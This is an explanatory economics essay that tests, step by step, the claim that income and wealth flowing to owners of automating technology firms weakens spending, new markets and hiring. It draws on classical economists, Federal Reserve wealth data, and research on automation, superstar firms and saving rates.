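# Does wealth concentration in large technology firms hold back new markets and jobs?

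## What is the claim, and which steps does it depend on?

Economists have disagreed for two centuries about whether an economy can run short of customers because too much income goes to too few people. The present-day argument is about automation and large technology firms. The argument is that when software and machines take over work, money that firms used to pay in wages goes to the firms' owners, a small group, so most people have less to spend. Companies then stop designing products for them, fewer new kinds of product find buyers, and employers need fewer people to make and sell new products.

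Written out, the argument has five steps:

1. Automation and the rise of a few technology firms move income and wealth from workers to the firms' owners.
2. Owners spend less of each extra dollar than workers do, so total spending weakens.
3. Firms follow the money and neglect poorer customers.
4. Fewer new markets open.
5. Employers hire fewer workers, which moves still more income away from workers and starts the chain again.

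If each of the five steps had an 80 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five are true would be about 33 percent. This shows how a claim can be unlikely even when each step it depends on is likely. It is not an estimate for this claim, because the steps are not really independent and each can be partly true.

### The terms, in one bakery

Suppose a bakery has $1,000 a week left after paying for flour and power. It pays $600 in wages and the owner keeps $400, so the labour share, the part of output that goes to workers, is 60 percent. Labour demand is the amount of work employers want to hire at a given wage, here 30 hours a week at $20 an hour. If the owner installs an automatic oven and the same bread takes only 20 hours, total wages fall to $400, the owner's income rises to $600 (ignoring the cost of the oven), and the labour share drops to 40 percent.

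Labour share and labour demand need not fall together. If the oven let the bakery double its business to $2,000 a week with 40 hours of work, wages would come to $800. The labour share would still be 40 percent, but the bakery would be employing more labour than before the oven arrived.

The marginal propensity to consume is the part of an extra dollar that a household spends. If it is 90 cents for the bakers and 40 cents for the owner, moving $200 a week from the bakers to the owner cuts the bakers' spending by $180 and raises the owner's by $80, so the town's shops lose $100 a week in sales. These figures are invented, but Keynes supposed in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936) that business owners probably spend less of an extra dollar than the average person.

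Aggregate demand is total spending by households, firms, government and foreign buyers. Household spending in the town has dropped by $100, but aggregate demand may be unchanged. The owner now saves $120 more a week and the bakers save $20 less. If the extra $100 of saving is used to pay builders for a second shop, total spending is back where it was.

### Where the chain can break

The second shop is one way for owners to get richer without total spending falling. A government that borrows and spends, or foreigners who buy more of the country's goods, would make up for the lost spending just as well.

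Total spending can also weaken without firms turning away from poorer customers. A retailer in a slump may do better with a cheap own-brand line than with a luxury one. And firms that do focus on rich customers may open just as many new markets, since a luxury can become an ordinary purchase once somebody finds a cheaper way to make it. The Swiss economist Jean-Charles-Léonard de Sismondi gave the example of glass windows in *Political Economy* (1815). Only palaces once had them, but by his day the poorest huts did too.

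New markets and new jobs are also different things. Robert Reich points out in *Why automation means we need a new economic model* (2015) that the messaging service WhatsApp had 55 employees and 450 million customers when Facebook bought it. That was a large new market with almost no direct hiring. Hospitals and care homes, by contrast, can take on staff for years without anyone inventing a new kind of product.

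Weaker hiring would not automatically concentrate wealth further, either. Employers save on wages when they hire fewer people, but firms also lose profits when they lose customers, so a large enough fall in sales would shrink the fortunes that started the process.

People use "concentration" for several separate facts. Wealth concentration means that a small share of households owns a large share of all assets. Sales concentration means that a few firms make a large share of an industry's sales. A stock market can also be top-heavy, with a handful of companies making up much of its total value. If one firm sold 90 percent of a country's phones and every adult held an equal share in it, phone sales would be extremely concentrated but the wealth held in the firm would not be. If a few hundred families owned a country's farmland and rented it to thousands of competing tenant farmers, wealth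 in farmland would be concentrated but crop sales would not be. A stock market can be top-heavy in either case, because share prices depend on the profits investors expect, whoever the investors are.

These facts matter at different steps in the argument. Whether total spending weakens depends on how income and wealth are spread across households. Sales concentration has more to do with whether a newcomer can enter a market. The concentration of stock market value in a few large companies matters mainly through the wealth effect, the change in spending that follows a change in the value of what people own.

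### From Sismondi to Lanier

Sismondi made a version of the argument in his 1815 book without claiming that the rich spend less. He granted that an income of ten thousand pounds is all spent on consumption, whether one man has it or a hundred share it. But a rich man cannot use vastly more articles than a poor man, so he buys finer ones, from a few highly skilled craftsmen and often from far away, and the large workshops that make ordinary goods get little of his money. Sismondi therefore preferred fifty peasant families in modest comfort to one rich farmer and fifty families of poor labourers, even if the rich farmer's land produced more. In today's terms, his argument is about which customers firms serve, with total spending held constant.

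Machines became central to Sismondi's argument in *New Principles of Political Economy* (1819), which Lenin quotes at length to attack it in *A Characterisation of Economic Romanticism* (1897). Sismondi supposed that a new machine lets one-tenth of the former workers make the same quantity of goods. If sales stay the same and the country has no foreign trade, the income of that group of workers falls by nine-tenths, their purchases fall with it, and the next year everyone's market is smaller. He concluded that as wealth gathers in fewer hands, the home market keeps shrinking and industry has to look for buyers abroad. This conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that sales stay the same, which leaves out what the manufacturer does with the wages he saves and what buyers do with the money they save if the goods get cheaper.

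In passages that Keynes reprints, the English economist Thomas Malthus argued that a country which tries to save too fast destroys the motive to produce. If everyone were content with the simplest food, clothing and houses, nobody would make any other kind. Malthus thought that landlords and capitalists might need to consume more themselves. On that view, a very unequal country can have full employment if its rich spend lavishly.

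This line of thought, which historians call underconsumption theory, then dropped out of respectable economics until 1889, when J. A. Hobson and A. F. Mummery published *The Physiology of Industry*. They argued that machines and buildings are useful only for making things that people consume. Saving adds machines and buildings while reducing consumption, so a community that saves too much ends up with more capacity than it can use. Hobson later traced the excess saving to unequal incomes, which made distribution central to the theory again.

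Keynes admired the book but thought it had one thing wrong. He wrote that idle factories are a secondary evil and appear only when investors misjudge the future. Investors who expect weak sales do not build the factories at all, which causes unemployment.

Reich, a former US labour secretary, applied the argument to the technology industry. In his account, twentieth-century growth was a circle in which higher pay let workers buy more of what they and others made, which created more jobs and higher pay. He then imagines an "iEverything", a small box that can produce anything its owner asks for. Nobody can buy one, because the box does all the work and nobody earns a wage. Reich calls this fanciful. It also has a gap, because a firm that cannot sell its machine makes no profit from it, so the extreme case has no rich owners. In his milder, practical forecast, profits go to a shrinking circle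 of executives and investors while most people do poorly paid work that depends on human attention and care. He does not expect a shortage of jobs, so he accepts the first steps of the chain and largely drops the last. In another column, *Labor Day 2028*, he adds that a basic income for everyone would be good for the billionaires too, since it would supply them with customers.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), starts from the same comparison of Kodak's payroll with Instagram's, but he does not mainly blame automation. He argues that Instagram was valuable because millions of people contributed to it without pay. Digital networks move what ordinary people produce "off the books" while the owners of the central computers collect money, and in his view this both centralises wealth and limits growth. He told Salon that markets work only if there are customers,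 and that customers come from a broad middle class. Yet he does not think the world will run out of new things to sell. In a chapter that Dyson and Lanier's *Share the Digital Wealth* reprints, he writes that each time machines take over one sort of task, others appear, and that the economic question is who gets paid for them. A sceptic could add, repeating an argument from 1803, that people who no longer pay for film can spend the money on something else.

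### "All output is somebody's income"

The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say argued in *A Treatise on Political Economy* (1803) that people ultimately buy products with other products, using money only as a means of exchange. Each new product therefore opens a market for others "to the full extent of its own value". In the bakery, $1,000 of bread is $1,000 of income both before and after the oven. By this argument, the owner now does some of the buying the bakers used to do, and total spending doesn't fall. Say allowed that producers could make too much of one particular good, but not of goods in general. In a note replying to Sismondi, he blamed the unsold stocks of English manufactures in foreign markets such as Brazil on how little those countries produced to buy them with.

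The accounting here is right. The weak point is Say's further assumption that sellers are as anxious to get rid of money as of goods. Keynes gave the example of a person who saves by not having dinner today. That decision doesn't commit them to buying dinner, or a pair of boots, later, so the cook loses business now and no other tradesman gets an order to replace it.

So the answer depends on what the owners do with their income, which they can invest as well as consume. Lenin complained that Sismondi counted only bread and clothing as consumption and forgot that machines, warehouses and factories are purchases too. Keynes made a similar criticism of the underconsumption school, which he thought neglected "the fact that there are two ways to expand output". In his example, an economy produces 100, of which 90 is consumption and 10 is investment, and would produce 115 at full employment. It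 could get there with consumption of 100 and investment of 15, or with consumption of 103 and investment of 12. When people consume less of their income, the economy can still reach full employment, but it needs more investment to do so.

In the bakery town, the amount is $100 a week. If the owner spends it on builders, the town's total spending does not fall. If the owner buys existing shares, the money passes to the seller, who faces the same choice. If it sits in a bank and nobody borrows it, the shops lose $100 and their staff have less to spend, so other businesses lose sales and the total loss grows. Keynes estimated that in a community which spends 80 percent of any extra income, a change in investment would change total income by about five times as much, or by two or three times where much of the spending goes abroad and the government borrows to support the unemployed. The 2026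 "Ghost GDP" scenario describes a whole economy in the position of the town where the money sits in the bank, with output rising but household spending not following.

Investment also depends on whether owners expect to sell what they produce. Keynes held that a low propensity to consume speeds the growth of capital only at full employment, and slows it when employment is lower. For example, a second bakery is a poor investment in a town whose bakers have just lost a third of their wages. The owner may still find something else worth investing in, such as serving customers in another town or making a product that nobody sells yet.

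## Why has so much wealth gathered in a few technology firms, and who owns it?

The bakery had one owner, so it was easy to see who gained from the automatic oven, but a large technology company has millions of shareholders. The first step of the argument therefore needs evidence that a small group owns most of the shares, and an explanation of why owners would be getting a larger part of what the economy produces.

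### Who holds American wealth

The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* has the most current US figures. It gives quarterly estimates of how household wealth is divided between groups, starting in the third quarter of 1989. Wealth here means net worth, which is everything a household owns, including pension rights, minus everything it owes.

Beren (2026) reports in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* that the richest 1 percent held 32.5 percent of U.S. household wealth in the second quarter of 2026, the highest share in the series. The next 9 percent held 36.4 percent, bringing the top tenth's share to 68.9 percent, while the bottom half held 2.3 percent. The 1989 figures below combine Beren's number for the bottom half with a Chinese financial site's summary of the same data, 金融界's *图解丨美国各阶层财富分化* (2026). The 1989 figure for the top 1 percent is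 100 percent minus the other groups' shares.

| Group of households | Share of wealth, 1989 | Share of wealth, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | about 23% | 32.5% |
| Next 9% | 38.0% | 36.4% |
| Next 40% | 35.7% | 28.8% |
| Bottom half | 3.5% | 2.3% |

Most of the top 1 percent's gain of nearly ten points in its share of wealth came from the 40 percent of households just above the middle, whose share fell by about seven points. These households are mostly homeowners with retirement accounts, and house values grew more slowly than stock values. The bottom half lost only about one point because it had so little wealth in the first place.

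The bottom half's share of wealth has recovered from a low of 0.4 percent around 2011, after the housing crash. Using an older version of the data, Axios (2019) reported that the group's net worth was minus $143 billion in the second quarter of 2010 and stayed below zero until early 2013. The Fed has since revised its estimates. When a group's assets and debts nearly cancel out, a small revision to either one can change its net worth a great deal, so the exact low point is uncertain, though the collapse itself is clear.

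Wealth is also concentrated within the top 1 percent. The top 0.1 percent held 15 percent of all household wealth in mid-2026. Their wealth has more than doubled since 2019, while the wealth of the rest of the top 1 percent has grown by 68 percent, according to *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The Stone Center (2025), a research centre on inequality in New York, points out that figures for the very largest fortunes are the least reliable, partly because some of the very rich hide money in tax havens. Hidden money would make the top group's true share higher than estimated.

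### Who owns the shares

Company ownership is much more unequal than wealth overall. Duprey (2026) reports in *The Richest 1% of Americans Own 88 Times More Stock* that the top 1 percent held $32.9 trillion in company shares and mutual funds in mid-2026, 88 times the $374 billion held by the bottom half. For total net worth, the ratio was 14 to 1. Shares made up more than half of the top 1 percent's wealth and less than a tenth of the bottom half's.

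The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* put shares in private corporations in the same category as publicly traded shares, so the trillions they report may include a family's stake in a chain of car dealerships. The figures therefore show who owns American companies in general, not who owns Apple or Nvidia, and nobody publishes an equally good breakdown for single firms.

The top 1 percent hold about 51 percent of the roughly $64 trillion in shares and mutual funds owned by households. If all share prices rose by 10 percent and nothing else changed, including workers' pay, the top 1 percent would gain about $3.3 trillion and the bottom half $37 billion. The top 1 percent's share of all wealth would rise from 32.5 to about 33.1 percent, a large increase for a single year.

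This matters because shares have become a bigger part of household wealth. They made up a record 33 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from about 27 percent at the peak of the internet boom in early 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). Elon Musk became the world's first trillionaire when his company SpaceX began trading on the stock market in June 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%* (2026). His gain came from the price investors put on the company's expected earnings, not from wages.

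Income inequality has recently narrowed slightly, even though the top's share of wealth has grown. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026), which reports on a survey the bank runs every three years, found that median family income rose 7 percent after inflation while average income fell 6 percent. Income fell for families at the top and rose modestly for families lower down. Timing is probably part of the reason. The survey asks about the previous year's income, so the 2022 round covered 2021, when a rising market led many rich families to sell shares at a profit. The first step of the argument requires both income and wealth to shift toward the top, but the two can move in opposite directions for years at a time, as they did here.

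### What the technology firms are worth, and whom they employ

At the end of 2025, six technology companies made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. The table shows their approximate value at that date and the number of employees in the annual reports they published during 2025. Walmart, a large employer outside the technology industry, is included for comparison.

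| Company | Value | Employees | Value per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $4.5 trillion | 36,000 | $125 million |
| Apple | $4.0 trillion | 166,000 | $24 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $3.8 trillion | 183,000 | $21 million |
| Microsoft | $3.6 trillion | 228,000 | $16 million |
| Amazon | $2.5 trillion | 1,556,000 | $1.6 million |
| Meta (Facebook) | $1.7 trillion | 74,000 | $23 million |
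| Walmart | $0.9 trillion | 2,100,000 | $0.4 million |

The six firms had about 2.2 million employees, more than two-thirds of them at Amazon, which runs warehouses. The other five together employed fewer than 700,000 people worldwide and were worth about $17.6 trillion.

Lanier makes the same point more sharply by comparing Kodak with Instagram. He writes that Kodak, at its height, employed more than 140,000 people and was worth $28 billion, while Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion in 2012. That is about $200,000 of company value per employee at Kodak and $77 million at Instagram.

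The employment figures for Kodak and Instagram are right, but they are weaker evidence of lost jobs than they seem. Instagram was 18 months old in April 2012, while Kodak's employment peaked about a century after its founding. Kodak also made film, paper, chemicals and cameras, which Instagram never did. People now post photographs from phones assembled in Asia, over networks that telephone companies maintain, and Instagram stored the photographs on computers it rented from Amazon. The workers behind those phones, networks and computers help to produce a shared photograph, but none of them was on Instagram's payroll. A fair count for Kodak would also include workers at the shops and laboratories that developed people's film.

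Instagram did not take Kodak's jobs. Digital cameras had largely replaced film by the time the app launched in 2010, and Kodak was already down to about 20,000 employees at the end of 2009.

The larger table has the same gaps. Nvidia designs chips and pays TSMC, a Taiwanese company with more than 80,000 employees, to make most of them. Contractors assemble Apple's phones, and hundreds of thousands of drivers who work for other companies deliver Amazon's parcels. Headcount per dollar of value therefore depends on how much work a company does itself, as well as how much work its products need.

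Some of the gap remains after these corrections. The people who assemble phones and deliver parcels earn wages but own almost none of the $4 trillion. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia had sales of about $3.6 million per employee, roughly eleven times Walmart's figure. Counting suppliers' staff would narrow the difference in jobs, but it would not change who owns the shares and so has a claim on the profits. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that technology firms destroy jobs. It better supports the claim that few of the people who do the work own a stake in its results.

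### How automation can raise the income of owners

Economists who study automation usually describe production as a list of tasks. Making bread, for example, involves mixing, kneading, shaping, baking and selling, and a firm gives each task to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Automation happens when a machine becomes able to do a task that only people could do before.

This pushes wages in two directions. The people who did the task now compete for the remaining tasks, which lowers pay. But, as with the bakery's oven, cheaper production can raise sales and the need for people in other tasks, and it leaves customers more to spend elsewhere. The balance depends on how much the machine saves. Suppose an hour of kneading by hand costs $20. A machine that does it for $19 removes $20 of wages and saves the bakery only $1, while one that does it for $5 removes the same wages but saves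 $15. Workers fare worst when a machine is barely cheaper than they are. New tasks for people can also make up for the old ones.

The main argument of *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2021) is that automation can permanently raise the return on wealth, meaning the yearly income that owners receive from each dollar of it.

Whether this happens depends on how savers respond. Suppose a machine costs $100,000, lasts forever and saves a firm $8,000 a year in wages. If savers will finance it for a 5 percent return, it costs the firm $5,000 a year, which leaves a gain of $3,000. Competition between firms will tend to pass that gain on to customers as lower prices. If savers want 7 percent, the machine costs $7,000 a year, and $2,000 of the $3,000 gain goes to whoever owns the machine.

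In the standard model of growth, the long-run return on capital is fixed. Automation makes firms want more machines, which raises the return for a while. Households then save more, firms install more machines, and the return falls back to where it was. Economists call this a perfectly elastic supply of capital. Owners have more capital but no better return on it, and the gains in productivity go to average wages.

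Moll and colleagues assume instead that savers provide more capital only at a higher return. In their model, households build up wealth until, at random, some of them lose everything they own and start again with only their wages, as might happen when a business fails or an heir spends an entire inheritance. Other households then have to save enough to replace the lost capital. The more capital the economy uses, the more is lost each year, and the higher the return has to be to persuade people to replace it.

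This gives a formula that is short enough to work through. Let *p* be the chance of losing everything in a given year, and *α* the share of net income that goes to owners of capital. If households count the value of their future wages as part of their wealth, capital is a fraction *α* of the total. Each year a fraction *p* of the capital vanishes, so to replace it the wealth of the lucky households must grow at a rate of *p* × *α*. People choose to let their wealth grow only if the return *r* is higher than their impatience, *ρ*, and the gap has to be larger if they dislike postponing consumption, which the number *σ* measures. The result is:

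*r* = *ρ* + *p* × *σ* × *α*

With invented values of 3 percent for *ρ*, 4 percent for *p* and 2 for *σ*, the return is 4.6 percent when capital receives 20 percent of income. If automation raises capital's share to 25 percent, the return rises to 5 percent and stays there.

A higher return widens the gaps between fortunes. In this model, a household gets very rich only by avoiding disaster for a long time, and a higher return shortens the time it needs. The proportion of households with at least *x* times the wealth of one that has just started again is *x* to the power of −1/*α*, where *α* is capital's share of income. If *α* rises from 20 to 25 percent, the proportion with at least ten times the starting wealth rises from one household in 100,000 to one in 10,000.

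Because capital has become more expensive, firms install fewer machines and produce less than in the textbook model. Real wages can stagnate or even fall in the long run, mainly for workers whose tasks machines can take over.

Moll and colleagues' basic model produces far less inequality than exists. Their measure of wealth inequality at the top runs from 0 to 1, where higher means more unequal. It is about 0.2 in the model and about 0.7 in the data. They therefore add risky investments, on which some people do very well, and the extended model can match the data.

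The decades-long fall in interest rates on US government bonds is an obvious problem for the theory, because greater demand for capital ought to have raised them. Moll and colleagues answer that rich households mostly own businesses and shares, so the relevant return is the one on the mix of assets they hold. Low interest rates can even help these households if they borrow to invest. Moll and colleagues estimate that the return on investors' wealth rose between 1980 and 2007. Economic growth erodes the relative size of old fortunes, and the gap between the return and growth widened by 0.7 to 2 percentage points.

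They then quantify the theory by simulating the automation of routine jobs in the United States since 1980. In the simulation, real wages fall at the bottom and in the middle of the income distribution, and income from capital becomes concentrated at the top. The measure of income inequality among the rich rises from 0.54 to 0.65, about 75 percent of the increase that Piketty, Saez and Zucman estimated from US data.

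To get that figure, Moll and colleagues chose the amount of automation so that their model would reproduce the whole fall in labour's share of national income. The exercise therefore shows how much inequality would follow if automation caused the whole fall, but it doesn't test whether it did. If weaker unions or shifts in sales between firms caused half of the fall, automation would explain correspondingly less of the inequality. Moll and colleagues describe the exercise as an exploration of what such models imply rather than a full quantitative account. Because it concerns routine jobs, it also does little to explain how Nvidia came to be worth $4.5 trillion.

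### How sales can shift to firms with small wage bills

The second mechanism is a shift of customers towards firms that pay workers a smaller share of output, which can happen without new machines. Suppose an industry has two firms. The old firm has $80 of output and pays $56 of it to workers, or 70 percent. The star firm has $20 of output and pays $6, or 30 percent. The industry's labour share is 62 percent. If customers then move to the star firm until each firm has $50 of output, workers get $35 at the old firm and $15 at the star firm. The labour share falls by 12 points, to 50 percent, although neither firm has changed how it divides its income. The labour share would also have fallen to 50 percent if customers had stayed put and the old firm had cut its workers' share from 70 to 55 percent.

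*The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn, Katz and colleagues, 2020) measures sales concentration in six sectors between 1982 and 2012, using the US Economic Census, which covers nearly all businesses in the industries it surveys. Sales became more concentrated in all six sectors. In the average manufacturing industry, the four largest firms' share of sales rose from about 38 to 43 percent. In retailing, it rose from about 15 to 30 percent.

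For each period they split the change in the labour share into three parts: the change in the average firm's labour share, counting small and large firms equally; the effect of sales moving towards firms whose labour share was already low; and the effect of firms opening and closing. They found that most of the fall came from sales moving between firms, and that the labour share of the average firm changed much less. The labour share fell more in industries where sales became more concentrated, and the pattern was similar in other rich countries.

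Very successful firms tend to have low labour shares for two reasons. Every firm needs some staff, such as managers, designers and programmers, however much it sells, and their pay takes up a smaller share of revenue as sales grow. Once programmers have written an app, serving another million users takes few extra people. Large firms also tend to charge prices further above their costs. Autor and colleagues suggest that the internet and international trade have made customers quicker to switch to the best or cheapest seller, which rewards the leading firm more than it used to. On this account, tougher competition can lead to concentration. Others think that the leaders have put up barriers against rivals.

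This explanation fits technology firms better than automation does, since it shows how a company can become extremely valuable without laying anyone off. But the evidence ends in 2012 and covers supermarkets and steelmakers as well as software. The explanation also predicts only a lower labour share, which need not mean fewer jobs. Walmart and Amazon, two of the firms that grew most in retailing, became the country's largest private employers.

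Neither mechanism explains the last few years well. Much of Nvidia's income comes from Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet, which buy its chips for their data centres, so that money moves from one group of shareholders to another. The rise in these firms' value reflects the profits investors expect from AI. Some of those profits might eventually come out of wages, but nobody has yet measured how much.

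### The labour share, and the argument over what lowered it

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the labour share for businesses outside farming at 53.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It was above 60 percent for most of the second half of the twentieth century. Profits have reached a record share of income, according to the headline of *Wealth of America’s richest 0.1 percent doubles since 2019* (2026) on the World Socialist Web Site, an outlet with an obvious political position. Americans still earn far more from wages than from assets. Duprey notes that in the second quarter of 2026 they earned wages and salaries at a yearly rate of $13.5 trillion and received $4.7 trillion in income from assets. The asset figure excludes profits that companies kept and gains on unsold shares.

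The labour share is an imperfect measure. A chief executive's salary counts as labour income, so pay can become far more unequal without the labour share moving. Statisticians also have to guess how much of a self-employed plumber's earnings is pay for work and how much is profit. The usual measure also counts the money firms need to replace worn-out equipment as income. Software and computers wear out faster than buildings, so a shift towards them lowers the labour share even if owners are no better off. These problems make the exact size of the fall uncertain, but few economists think they account for all of it.

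The cause is much more controversial. Paul Krugman, who won the 2008 Nobel prize in economics, says the big change between 1980 and 2000 was that some workers' earnings pulled away from others'. Since then, he argues, a small group that lives mostly off its assets has taken a growing share of the economy's rewards, which he calls "rising oligarchy". In *Technology, Capital and Skills*, Krugman (2026) connects AI to the economist David Ricardo's change of mind about machinery. Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery was no threat to workers, but by 1821 he had concluded that replacing labour with it was often harmful to them. Krugman does not think that technology acts alone, though. In *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, Krugman (2026) argues that AI would do less damage if it had arrived in the far more equal America of the 1950s or 1960s.

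The Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank that campaigns for higher pay, rejects technology as the explanation for past inequality. Since 1979, only the top tenth of earners have had pay growth close to productivity growth. The institute's economists blame deliberate policy choices, including the failure to protect unions, a minimum wage that lawmakers left unchanged for long periods, and too much tolerance of unemployment. They call technology an "alibi" for the people who made these choices, which in their view also moved income from wages to profits.

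The institute's economists disagree with the technology account because they think employers have a good deal of power over wages. Changing jobs is hard, since a worker has to find an opening, rearrange childcare, perhaps switch health insurance and leave friends behind. An employer can therefore pay somewhat less than a worker is worth to the firm without losing them, and laws and unions can change wages a lot with no change in technology. If employers instead competed hard for staff, pay would follow what workers are worth to firms. Any big change in pay would then have to come from a change in supply or demand, and technology would be the obvious explanation. The institute's economists add that technology's effect on demand for workers is often inferred by assuming a competitive market, and that there is little direct evidence of it.

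Their best historical evidence comes from the late 1990s, when the internet was spreading, productivity was growing quickly, and wages rose for most workers because unemployment was very low. If fast technical change hurt workers, those years should have been among the worst for them.

This is strong evidence against the idea that technology in general harms workers, but weaker evidence against the task account, in which the machines that harm workers most are those that barely save money. Such machines add almost nothing to productivity, so a period with many of them would look like one of slow technical progress. The technology of the 1990s boom may have been mostly of a more productive kind.

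The findings on superstar firms are also a problem for the institute's side. If employers in general had gained power over their workers, the labour share should have fallen inside the typical firm, but most of the decline came from sales moving between firms. Weak bargaining power could still explain why workers at the growing firms did not get a larger part of the gains, though the existing data make this hard to settle. The institute's economists say that employers often use new technology to claim more of what a firm produces, and they accept that AI could turn out to be different. Both sides agree that owners' share of income has grown, which matters more for the first step of the argument than their dispute over the cause. They would disagree about whether the same change would have to happen in a country with strong unions and low unemployment.

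### Pension funds and small savers

A common reply is that most Americans are among the owners of technology firms. *Funds Democratize Investing in the United States*, from the Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade body, reports that 76 million households owned regulated funds in 2025, up from 50.6 million two decades earlier. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 has about a third of its money in the six companies above. Fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock are among the largest registered shareholders of these companies and hold the shares on behalf of savers.

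Many families own shares, but the amounts they own differ widely. Beren (2026) reports in *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly* that 56 percent of families held shares in some form in the Federal Reserve's 2025 survey, down slightly from 58 percent in 2022. Among the 19 percent who held individual shares directly, the median holding was $30,000 and the average was $524,300, so a small number of very large portfolios contained most of the money. In the 2022 survey, the typical holding in the bottom half was $12,600, according to Beren (2026) in *58% of Americans Own Stocks*.

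A better objection is that the figure of 51 percent for the top 1 percent leaves out shares that workplace pension funds hold for their members. Counting them would lower it. But the net worth figures already include pension rights, and they set a limit on how much difference this can make. With pensions, houses and savings included, the bottom half of households had $4.3 trillion in mid-2026, about an eighth of what the top 1 percent held in shares and funds alone. The next 40 percent had about $53 trillion, and for many of these households a pension is a real stake in company profits. But members of traditional pension schemes, which promise a fixed payment, gain little when share prices rise, because the employer who runs the scheme keeps most of the benefit and bears most of the risk.

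Even $50,000 in an index fund does not protect a worker much against lower pay. About $16,700 of that money is in the six technology companies, so if their shares rise by 20 percent, the worker gains about $3,300, once. The median full-time worker earned $1,251 a week in mid-2026, or about $65,000 a year. A 5 percent pay cut would cost that worker about $3,250 every year, so the gain on the shares would make up for only the first year.

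## Does total spending fall when income moves to the wealthy?

Suppose that income worth 1 percent of GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year, moves from workers to the owners of firms. In the United States that is about $300 billion. If workers cut their spending by 70 cents for each dollar they lose and owners spend 30 cents of each dollar they gain, workers spend $210 billion less and owners spend $90 billion more. Businesses lose $120 billion of sales, or 0.4 percent of GDP.

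That is only the first round of losses, because they spread from business to business, as in the bakery town. If each dollar of lost income reduces domestic spending by another 50 cents, the losses add up to 0.8 percent of GDP. For comparison, US output fell by about 1.4 percent in the recession of 1990–91.

The loss would be smaller if the spending gap between workers and owners were less than 40 cents. It would disappear if others borrowed and spent what the owners save.

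### Do richer households save more?

The answer looks obvious from household surveys. The income and spending figures in this table come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026), the official US survey of household spending, and the other two columns are calculated from these figures.

| Fifth of households, by income | Income before tax | Spending | Spent per dollar of income | Spent per extra dollar, compared with the fifth below |
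|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | $18,125 | $37,935 | $2.09 | |
| Second | $46,080 | $51,405 | $1.12 | $0.48 |
| Third | $78,584 | $68,983 | $0.88 | $0.54 |
| Fourth | $126,349 | $92,250 | $0.73 | $0.49 |
| Highest | $286,188 | $159,512 | $0.56 | $0.42 |

Spending per dollar of income falls steeply from the lowest income group in the table to the highest. But the worked example depends on how much of an extra dollar each group spends, and that differs by at most 12 cents. The last column is only a rough guide, since it compares different families rather than following one family through a pay rise. Still, it shows that groups can differ a lot in average saving but little in how much of an extra dollar they spend.

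The lowest fifth by income can spend twice its income in a single year, though not indefinitely, because it includes students, retired people living on savings, and shopkeepers who had a bad year. The highest fifth includes salespeople who had an unusually good year and saved the bonus. Ranking people by a single year's income therefore makes the rich look thriftier than they are. Economists argued through the 1950s and 1960s about whether the rich would still save a larger share of their income than the poor once this effect was removed.

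Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes (2004), in *Do the Rich Save More?*, estimated the lifetime incomes of households in three US surveys and found that saving rates rise strongly with lifetime income. The share saved out of an extra dollar also rises, but more weakly. Dynan and colleagues think that people with high lifetime incomes save more because they face uncertain incomes and medical bills and want to leave money to their heirs. Poorer households also have less reason to save where public benefits go only to people with few assets.

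Age could also distort comparisons of saving between income groups, because people in their fifties both earn more and save more than people in their twenties. In *What explains the decline in r∗?* (2021), the economists Atif Mian, Ludwig Straub and Amir Sufi account for this by comparing people born in the same years. In each birth group, the saving rate of the top tenth by income was 10 to 20 percentage points higher than that of the rest. With a gap of 15 points, a shift of 10 percent of national income to the top tenth would raise total saving by 1.5 percent of national income if each group's saving rate stayed the same.

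Statisticians at two US government agencies have since estimated saving for the whole population. In *The Polarization of Personal Saving*, Gindelsky and Martin (2024) matched households in an income survey with similar households in a spending survey, then scaled the results to match national totals. In 2017, the top fifth had 48.0 percent of after-tax income and did 35.5 percent of consumer spending. The top 1 percent saved 83 percent of their income, while the bottom tenth spent more than twice their income.

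The estimates at the extremes are doubtful. Gindelsky and Martin found some households in the lowest fifth by income but the highest fifth by spending. Compared with households at the bottom of both rankings, these were more than seven times as likely to have a bachelor's degree and three times as likely to own their home, so many of them had probably left out some income. The estimates also exclude private pension payments and profits from selling shares. Since no tax records exist for spending, Gindelsky and Martin had to use their own judgement to estimate how much the biggest spenders spend.

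The strongest evidence against the idea that the wealthy save a larger share of their income comes from Norwegian government records, which cover the income and wealth of the whole population. *Saving Behavior Across the Wealth Distribution* (Fagereng, Holm and colleagues, 2025) found that wealthy Norwegians save about the same share as everyone else, unless the rising value of their assets is counted as saving.

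Say two households each earn $100,000 after tax and spend $90,000, and one of them also owns $1 million of shares that gain 5 percent in the year. Both save 10 percent of their income if the gain isn't counted. Counting the gain, the richer household saves $60,000 out of $150,000, or 40 percent. Fagereng and colleagues call this "saving by holding". They estimate that it explains up to 80 percent of the rise in Norway's wealth from about four times the country's yearly income in 1995 to about seven times in 2015.

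An unspent gain of this kind does not reduce anyone's income, because the $50,000 was never wages or a bakery's sales. Profits that a company keeps instead of paying out as dividends are a partial exception. They make its shares more valuable, so they reach shareholders as a capital gain, but the company's suppliers receive none of the money unless the company invests it.

The Norwegian and American findings are compatible because the Norwegian ones rank people by wealth and the American ones by income. A retired couple, for example, can have a large fortune and a small income. Technology firms' owners are better described by their wealth than by their salaries. If they behave like wealthy Norwegians, the gap in the worked example could be close to zero.

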